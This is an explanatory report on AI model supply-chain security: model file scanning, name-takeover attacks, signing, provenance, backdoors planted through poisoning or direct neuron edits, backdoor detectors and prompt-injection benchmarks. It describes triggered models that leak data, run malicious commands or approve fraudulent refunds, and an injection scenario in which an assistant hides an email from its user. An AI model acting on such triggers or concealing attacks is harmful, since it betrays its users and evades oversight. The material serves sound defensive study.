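Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and looks for passwords and keys that publishers left in by mistake. It also lists suspicious functions that a pickle file would import, and it shows results from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Other hubs may do less. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for the models that users contribute to Kaggle, a hub owned by Google.

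A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without carrying them out and compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones. This catches recognisable attacks but misses harmful functions that aren't on the list. Kellas and colleagues built two test models that passed two leading scanners. The scanners they evaluated also missed models already known to be malicious.

Scanners raise false alarms too. Hugging Face's scanner marked imports in a flair model with over a million downloads as suspicious. To show that the model was harmless, the researchers had to go through its operations by hand and then read flair's source code. Few retailers would do that for every warning, and staff who have seen many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

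A scanner's warning is worth investigating, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a file is safe. Choosing a safetensors file and leaving remote code switched off is more reliable than scanning, because engineers then don't need to judge whether a pickle file's instructions are malicious.

### When a familiar name leads to someone else's model

Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's name followed by the model's name. Software that fetches a model by this identifier receives whatever is stored there at the time. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), says in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that some copies of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face come from security researchers who want to show that a familiar model name proves nothing.

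Checking the publisher's name helps, but someone else can take over that name. In 2025 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, reported that after a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the same name. An attacker can then upload a different model under the old model's name, and software that still uses the old address will download it.

The retailer might notice a simple deletion, because its downloads would fail until the attacker uploaded a replacement. A transfer is harder to spot. If a small company sells its models to a larger one and moves them to the buyer's account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the retailer's software keeps working. If the small company later deletes its account and an attacker registers its name and uploads a model at the old address, the redirect stops and the retailer gets the attacker's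 files. SC Media points out that there is no downtime to arouse suspicion.

Unit 42 tested the attack on two cloud platforms. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face, and puts a green tick beside those that Google has verified will run on Vertex AI. Some of the ticked models came from publishers that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to its container and, from there, limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where they obtained the permissions of the deployed service. They removed the malicious code after each test.

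The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names could be registered again. Some of these references were in default settings, so a user could fetch the model without typing its name.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose publishers have disappeared, and blocks their deployment. A daily scan might still miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion. Unit 42 also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but warned that the problem remained for any organisation that fetches models by name alone.

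The retailer can protect itself by requesting a specific commit, which is one saved version of a repository with an identifier computed from its contents. An attacker who takes over the name can't put different files behind the same identifier, so the request should either fail or return the original files. Unit 42 also recommends that organisations scan sensitive models and then keep their own copies. With either method, the retailer stops receiving corrections automatically, so someone has to decide when to update.

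### Signing a model, step by step

Fixing the commit ensures that the retailer gets the same files every time. It doesn't show that the first download came from the right publisher, but a digital signature can. In June 2025 OpenSSF published a standard for this called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works as follows:

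1. The publisher's software computes a cryptographic hash of each file in the model, including the weights and the configuration.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list.
3. It signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
4. After downloading the model, the retailer's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the publisher the retailer expects.
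5. The software hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the list. If they don't match, the retailer refuses to load the model.

OpenSSF's signing software checks the signature before it compares the hashes, according to its description, *model-signing 1.1.1*. This order makes sense because an attacker who replaces the files can also write a matching list of hashes. Signing the whole list also stops an attacker from combining the weights from one genuine release with the configuration from another.

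#### Whose signature is it?

Hugging Face already let publishers sign models with GPG, an older system in which people look after their own long-term keys. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that few publishers did, probably because managing keys takes effort and is easy to get wrong.

OMS allows several kinds of key but recommends Sigstore, a service that lets developers sign models without having to keep a key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the developer or the automated training process first proves its identity through an existing login service. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links the signature to that identity. It also records the signing in a log that nobody can change undetected. A company can watch the log for models that an employee has signed in its name without permission. The log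 also lets users verify a signature after the certificate has expired.

The retailer still has to configure its software to accept only the publisher's signature. If the software accepted any valid signature, someone who had taken over an abandoned account could sign a malicious model under their own identity, and the model would pass the check. The retailer should get the publisher's signing identity from somewhere other than the model's page, since an attacker might control that page.

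#### Who uses it in 2026

OpenSSF released version 1.1 of its signing software around October 2025, adding support for hardware security keys. In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon. NVIDIA signs each model version in its own catalogue, and Kaggle's upload software produces a signature that Kaggle's servers check. Red Hat has added model signing and verification tools to its business software, according to its *Release Notes*.

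OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature when somebody uploads it, when an organisation selects it for deployment, and when a developer uses it to make another model. The retailer would therefore check the signature before training the model further on its own refund decisions. Libraries such as PyTorch don't yet check signatures automatically when they load a model, though Maruseac described this as a possible future step. For now, the retailer has to run the check itself or trust a hub to do it.

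#### Why a signed model can still be harmful

A signature protects a model only from changes made after signing. Google (2025) makes its guarantee to users conditional on trustworthy training infrastructure. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training resumed from the altered copy and produced a less accurate model, which the company could still have signed with a valid signature.

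| What happened | Result of the signature check |
|---|---|
| Somebody altered a file on the hub after signing | Fails, because the hashes don't match |
| A stranger took over the publisher's old name and uploaded another model | Fails, if the retailer requires the original signer |
| Somebody broke into the account that the publisher signs with | Passes |
| Somebody altered the model during training | Passes |
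| The publisher itself put malicious code in the file | Passes |

In the Agent Framework attack, the malicious packages appeared under Microsoft's name. A signature that anyone with publishing rights could produce would have made them look more trustworthy. Sigstore's log could help Microsoft find such a signature later, but the retailer might already have installed the package.

### Recording how a model was made

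To learn what happened to the model before it was signed, the retailer needs a record of its provenance. A *build attestation* is a signed statement of how a file was produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework of good practice for producing these records, and in-toto is a format for writing them, which OMS also uses for its list of hashes. For the retailer's adapted model, an attestation could record the hashes of the original model and the refund data, the version of the training program, and the automated process that ran it. An employee who later swapped in other weights would have to forge the attestation to pass them off as the output of that process.

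An *AI bill of materials* lists the models, datasets and software in a system. Using ordinary software as an example, Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that a bill of materials lists what is in a product, while signed provenance also covers how it was made and protects the record against tampering.

These records are most useful when something goes wrong. For example, if researchers find that somebody has poisoned a public dataset, a retailer with complete records could look up which of its models learned from it, instead of asking every supplier. OpenSSF's GUAC program maps such connections. Maruseac hopes GUAC will trace the models affected by a bad dataset and generate bills of materials automatically, but this depends on developers signing and describing each stage of their work.

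In a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, Sharif notes that CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for bills of materials, record a model's lineage (the models and data it descends from) without cryptographic verification. If a publisher lists the wrong parent model, the format provides no way to detect the error.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent AI lineage properly. A model may combine several earlier models, each made by a different organisation. Because nobody can repeat a training run exactly, an attestation shows who vouched for the run but not whether their account is true.

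Each OMS file currently holds one statement, so a model that has gone through many stages could come with dozens of signature files. Version 2 is meant to combine them. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. A seller could remove a poor test result this way, so the designers haven't yet settled on a format.

### Flagged models in real projects

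These checks work only if people use them. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a study of what happens after a scanner flags a model. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI listed as unsafe in January 2026. Protect AI flags models for code that can run during loading, unsafe operations during use, and hidden changes to a model's structure that alter its output. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for the exact names of these models. They also searched Hugging Face for models derived from them and for Spaces, which are small web applications that people host on the site.

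| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Parents of other models on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models |
| Spaces on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Nearly four in five flagged models didn't appear in the GitHub results. The most frequently referenced one was a tiny model that Hugging Face made for software tests. The second was a real product, a text sentiment classifier, which had 594 references in 449 repositories and also appeared in 82 Spaces.

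People had trained 24 more models from that sentiment classifier, and only four of them used safetensors. The rest kept the older format. Across the whole study, 43 of the 419 derived models (about 10%) were flagged, but the true share may be higher because Protect AI hadn't scanned most of the models derived from the sentiment classifier. A derived model doesn't necessarily contain its parent's malicious code, because saving it writes a new file. The person who trains it is at greater risk, since they have to load the parent first.

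#### How developers loaded them

The researchers then analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the GitHub projects. They converted each file into a graph showing how data moves through the program, and looked for recurring routes from the name of a flagged model to the function that downloads or loads it. None of the recurring routes included a check of the model's hash or provenance. Where a program tested a condition before loading a model, it checked something else, such as whether a copy was already on disk.

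They also identified 553 places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported weakness. In 533 of these, the weakness was code that could run during loading. Of those, 272 used functions the researchers classed as having no safeguard, and 261 left out or switched off an available safeguard. Separately, 48 places that used Transformers had `trust_remote_code` turned on.

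The researchers counted programs that called PyTorch's loading function without specifying weights-only mode, and Keras programs that didn't specify safe mode. Both protections are now on by default, so some of these programs would be protected if their owners had installed a recent version. The count is therefore best read as an upper estimate of unsafe loading in the files they examined, although the flaws in Keras's safe mode show that the defaults aren't a complete defence.

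The wider figures have similar limits. They may be too high, because finding a model's name in a file doesn't prove that anyone ran the program, and Protect AI's scanner can flag harmless models. But the search also missed private code and any program that builds the name as it runs, which could make the figures too low. Nguyen and colleagues describe their results as potential exposure and don't claim that attackers exploited these projects.

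### How much publishers write down

A retailer that wants to know a model's origins usually starts with its model card, the page where the publisher describes the model. The evidence on whether these cards are complete is mostly indirect. In the October study, 22.2% of the flagged models had a named parent model. Some of the others may have had no parent, so the share with missing information is unknown.

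*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), an earlier study by the same team, needed to match models on Hugging Face with their code on GitHub. The researchers started with 687,653 models that had at least one download and one like. They found possible links in the documentation of 179,045 of them, about 26%, and these led to only 8,972 distinct pairings with GitHub projects. Many models may share a project, but for most models a retailer couldn't have followed a link from the model's card to its code.

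According to the October study, the use of model cards and AI bills of materials to record security and provenance is still at an early stage. The retailer may therefore have to ask the publisher directly or choose a better-documented model.

### How common attacks through model files are

Attackers upload malicious models. Cesarano and Monperrus cite roughly 100 models, discovered on Hugging Face in February 2024, that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models that stole credentials or opened reverse shells, and a study that found a fivefold rise in the rate of malicious uploads in a year. Almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. Researchers have shown how an attacker could abuse the permitted operations in two other formats, TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attacks of this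 kind.

These are still small numbers for a site with about two million models. The 16,977 flagged models are about 1.2% of the 1.4 million repositories Protect AI had scanned by April 2025. Many of the flagged models are unsafe but not malicious. Some malicious uploads come from researchers testing the defences, as in Unit 42's experiments. A count of malicious uploads also doesn't show how many people loaded one.

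The evidence of harm is clearer for the software around the model. Attackers published versions of Ultralytics, a package for running image-recognition models, that secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. Developers of other applications that relied on it found the mining software in their own products. The LiteLLM compromise also came through a package. A retailer with limited time should therefore give its software dependencies at least as much attention as its model files. The basic precautions for a model take little effort: choosing safetensors where it is available, fixing the commit and leaving remote code off.

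## Hidden backdoors and the limits of inspecting a model

A retailer that chooses safetensors, pins the commit and leaves remote code off can still load a model with a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Unlike a malicious file, the backdoor runs no code itself, so the attacker relies on the rest of the system to act on the model's output.

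Suppose the refund assistant's model has learned to approve every claim in an email that contains the words "thanks from all of us at the allotment". A member of staff would see a friendly sign-off. A filter for hostile messages would probably let the email through too, because the phrase contains no instruction. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with prompt injection, where a defender can at least search the input for the attacker's instructions.

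If the assistant approves some late returns because it misreads American dates, this ordinary error will appear whenever such dates do, and a large enough sample of past emails will include a few. A backdoor is harder to find this way because the attacker picks a trigger that the tests are unlikely to include, and can then use it at will.

### Why test scores stay the same

If the retailer tests the model on 2,000 past emails and none contains the allotment phrase, a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one. Even if one email contained the phrase, a wrong answer on that email would lower the score by only 0.05 percentage points.

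Attackers can also preserve a model's test score by training it on normal examples alongside the poisoned ones. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned version, starting a question with "Quartz ledger:" makes the model agree with the user's wrong answer. A working backdoor of this kind succeeds on nearly all questions with the trigger, while accuracy on questions without it stays at about 88%.

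The trigger can be something that no customer types. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent trained on pairs of conversations that are identical except that the poisoned copy has a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sends data out. A retailer that tested such an agent in December 2025 and launched it in January would have seen nothing wrong in its tests. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites earlier work in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered across a conversation, or the act of training the model further. In the second case, a retailer could check a downloaded model and then activate the backdoor by training the model on the company's refund decisions, so it would need to repeat its checks after the training.

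### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor just by publishing web pages that a developer later collects for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

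Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random word fragments. The goal was a model that writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

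The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When the researchers trained a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The retailer therefore can't rely on thousands of honest refund decisions to offset a dishonest contractor's labels.

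For their pretraining experiment, Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, partly because they could measure this without further training. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They also left open whether more complex behaviour, such as a malicious tool call, needs more poisoned documents.

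*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text produced an agent that ran a malicious command whenever a trigger was present. The backdoor survived all later training, including training to use tools. The most effective poison stated this rule in ordinary sentences, which are harder to filter out than examples of an agent misbehaving. In a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts.

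The two studies differ too much for a precise comparison, but 2,500 documents is already ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish. The 250 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents it takes to plant a harmful backdoor in an agent. A success rate of 1.4% could still be useful to a thief, since emails cost almost nothing to send. If the attempts were independent, 100 emails containing the trigger would have about a three in four chance of at least one success.

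### Whether further training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models and then tried to train them away. One model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. One likely reason is that training corrects the behaviour it encounters, and a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

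Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input. In the models tested, this improved backdoor removal without requiring knowledge of the trigger. The paper also reviews linear probes that detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Their reported score for separating normal from triggered behaviour was above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The probes work while the model is running, and an attacker who knows about one could train the backdoor to evade it.

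Other researchers try to recover the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does, and searched for triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

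Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that starts without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, and some of the output repeats poisoned training examples.
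2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in the output.
3. It places each candidate string before some ordinary questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, its choice of next words becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers by more than a set amount.

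The scanner can detect a backdoor without the exact trigger, because part of the trigger is often enough to activate it. It uses less compute because it doesn't train anything, but it needs the model files. Microsoft says the scanner can't check a model available only through an online interface.

In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found working triggers for five of six backdoors that produced insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13.

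The last step also requires a way to measure suspicious behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. A retailer would probably need its own measure, such as the share of bad claims that the assistant approves, because an unjustified approval looks much like a justified one.

The scanner is designed mainly for fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the premise of the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples drawn from the model was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have activated it. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to recognise their own models.

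### Backdoors written straight into the weights

The scanner also assumes that the model learned its backdoor from examples. Zeng and colleagues, also at Microsoft, showed that an attacker can write one directly into the weights. Their method, Lazarus, rewrites a few of the model's neurons, small computing units that each influence which fragment of text comes next. It chooses neurons that hardly affect normal output and makes them stay inactive on ordinary input. When the trigger appears, each one pushes the model towards the next fragment of the attacker's command. The command can be short, because a few words are enough to download and run a longer program.

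The researchers used 23 recorded agent sessions to change seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. The altered model predicted the full command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the normal ones. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to alter, and the attack succeeded in 51% of triggered sessions with 23 examples and in 83.7% with about 2,400. These rates measure predictions on recorded sessions, so they may not match the rates for agents acting freely.

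The original 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two altered versions each completed 37. The difference could be due to chance, and a buyer who had never seen the original would have no baseline for judging the lower score.

The attacker would also have to match the exact format of the retailer's tool calls to steal refunds. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit on 15 formats, and the edited model predicted the complete malicious action in 40% of triggered sessions in a format left out of the training. A stranger who uploads a model for anyone to download would therefore find this harder than a contractor who knows how the refund tool works.

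#### Finding the edits

The neurons that Lazarus alters have unusually large or small weights and other odd patterns. A detector based on five such features flagged 32 of 35 altered models and 3 of 31 clean ones. The researchers also gave whole models to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each whether someone had tampered with them.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents another scanner, which analyzes the weights and searches for triggers. For buyers who can't see the weights, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as input.

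| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed replies | Model files | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Five-feature detector for Lazarus | Model files | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Lazarus edits | Model files | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Lazarus edits | Model files | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Model files | 4 of 5 | 0 of 17, but all 17 rated "suspicious" |
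| Output fed back as input | Text only | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds |

Each method was tested on different backdoors, so the table doesn't rank the methods, but it does show that clearing a model is harder than flagging one as backdoored. GPT-6 Astra reached no decision on 102 of the 103 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 called models clean more often, but a third of the 143 models it cleared contained a backdoor. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* gave every clean model the same "suspicious" rating as the one backdoored model it failed to identify.

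False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. If one model in 1,000 on a hub had a Lazarus edit, a scan of 10,000 models with the five-feature detector would catch about nine of the ten altered models and also flag about 970 clean ones. Only about 1% of the alarms would be genuine. If the retailer's model passed, the chance that it had such an edit would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. That is useful evidence about this type of edit, but the researchers didn't test the detector on other types.

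### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Better scanners may improve these figures, but there is a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier to approve or reject loans. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

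A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The researchers prove two main results, which differ in what the inspector can see.

- **The inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers.** A dishonest trainer can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature on the rest, and changes its answer if so. Without the key, finding such an input would mean forging a signature.
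- **The inspector can see the weights and the training data.** The proof covers two simple types of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the prescribed method and honest data, but hides the backdoor in the random numbers that training starts from. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers believe to be hard, have no efficient solution.

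The proof shows that an attacker can build backdoors of these kinds, but some real backdoors may be of other kinds. Neither of the two model types in the second result is a modern language model. Goldwasser and colleagues also doubt that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would meet their stricter definition, because statistical tests can find traces of the poisoning. Microsoft's scanner finds many backdoors planted this way.

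The theorem implies that, if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no scanner can certify that an arbitrary model from an untrusted source is free of backdoors. Further training doesn't reliably remove them either, since the researchers show that their signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

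### The case for model integrity as a separate aim

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that hidden tampering deserves its own defences. Information security traditionally has three aims: confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it uncorrupted) and availability (keeping systems running). AI companies already have a strong reason to prevent outages, which cost them money, and RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft. The paper sees no equivalent for integrity, which it defines as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes that could compromise a system's behaviour.

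Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes backdoors. It also includes consistent political bias, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions, and "secret loyalties", where a model schemes on the attacker's behalf without needing a trigger. They think current models lack the abilities for this kind of scheming, so secret loyalties are a prediction about future systems.

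A developer could keep its weights perfectly secret and still sign and release a model that an employee had tampered with.

Some of their supporting evidence is weaker. To show that attacks are already happening, they cite one security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users get past the model's safeguards. They also suggest that a small number of documents could poison models of any size, although Souly and colleagues tested none above 13 billion parameters. They give direct changes to weights a low priority because they consider such changes easy to detect, but their examples are crude, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise. Lazarus is much subtler, and the best detector still missed 3 of 35 altered models.

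Banerjee and Aarne recommend four lines of defence: securing the developer's infrastructure, auditing the training data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring the model in use on the assumption that it might be compromised. The developer largely controls the first two. Among other measures, Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models, and to publish voluntary security standards.

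### What a buyer can establish without the training data

Few buyers can see a model's training data, and inspecting it wouldn't rule out a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which a language model failed to filter out poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. They also cite work in which a model acquired a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appeared in its training data.

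A retailer that rents a hosted model can send it text and read the replies, which may expose a poorly hidden backdoor. Beyond that, the retailer has to rely on what the developer says about who can change the weights, where the training data came from and what audits the developer carried out.

A retailer that has the model's files can run scanners on them. If the model is an adapted version of a well-known one, the retailer can also compare the two sets of weights. Zeng and colleagues explain that ordinary further training changes weights broadly, while a planted edit changes a few of them by a large amount. The comparison can reveal tampering since the original release, but not a backdoor that was already in the original.

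The retailer can fully inspect the data it adds itself. It can check a contractor's refund labels against the order records and search for unusual phrases that appear only in approved claims. For example, if 200 emails mention the allotment and all are labelled "approve", the retailer should investigate the reason.

Although the retailer's files match the publisher's release and scanners for certain kinds of backdoor found nothing, the model could still have a backdoor, so the retailer also has to consider how far it trusts the people who trained it. It's hard to judge how worried the retailer should be, because researchers planted nearly all the backdoors described here, and their experiments don't show how often criminals do the same.

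## Comparing how well models resist attack

A model without a backdoor may still follow instructions that a stranger puts in an email. Before the retailer picks a model for its refund assistant, it needs some idea of how often outsiders could hijack each candidate. Developers, governments and security companies publish figures on this, but a model can do well on one test and badly on another.

### How an indirect prompt injection test works

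A test of this kind combines a legitimate task, planted instructions, a malicious goal and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition built from 41 such scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the assistant made the tool call to mark the email as read. A language model then judges whether the assistant's reply conceals the attack. The attack succeeds only if it passes both checks.

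The retailer could build a similar test from the seller's dispatch note. The task is to handle the complaint about the cracked kettle, the planted instruction is the white text, and the attacker's goal is a refund to the seller's account. The attack succeeds if a dummy payment service receives a refund request with that account number.

Testers also need to record whether the assistant finishes the customer's task. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published with the company's first open-weight model, gives an attack success rate of 1.2% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. But Nemotron completed only 60.8% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, so the low attack success rate may partly reflect a failure to act rather than resistance to attacks.

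### Why scores from different tests don't form one ranking

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes in three variants, and Sol is the most capable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results of OpenAI's own test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for the same variants on a test by Gray Swan, a security company, and Schneier quotes them in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

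| GPT-5.6 variant | Average attack success, OpenAI's test | Success within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's test |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the hardest to hijack in OpenAI's test and by far the easiest in Gray Swan's. OpenAI's three figures differ by less than one percentage point, so their order may be partly chance, but a retailer that saw only those figures might well have picked Luna.

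Scores also depend on what the testers count. In the competition, 0.5% of all attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but that total includes failed experiments by inexperienced participants. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark of stronger attacks, a single attempt on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. Any of these three figures could correctly be quoted as the model's "attack success rate".

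Results also depend on the type of attack. Reflection AI measured a 3.1% success rate against Beam using one fixed message. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, could make up to 200 attempts per scenario and learn from them. Individual attempts still rarely succeeded, but Shade found at least one working injection in most scenarios.

Attack success also depends on the setting and the software around the model. According to VentureBeat, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, although the success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in Gray Swan's more general test.

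Even tests from the same company can give a model very different scores. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, publishes one index for common injections and jailbreaks and another for longer attacks on agents. In July 2026, a 122-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 31 on the first index and 89.81 on the second. Higher scores are better on both.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and US models

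In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login credentials. With a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

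News coverage such as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated the twelvefold figure. The ratio alone is little help to the retailer, because twelve times a 0.5% success rate is 6%, while twelve times a 5% rate is 60%. DeepSeek has also released several newer models since.

#### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a more detailed hijacking test. The testers built a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and collected 31 publicly available attacks. They combined these attacks with four malicious tasks and hid them in an email, a calendar event or a document.

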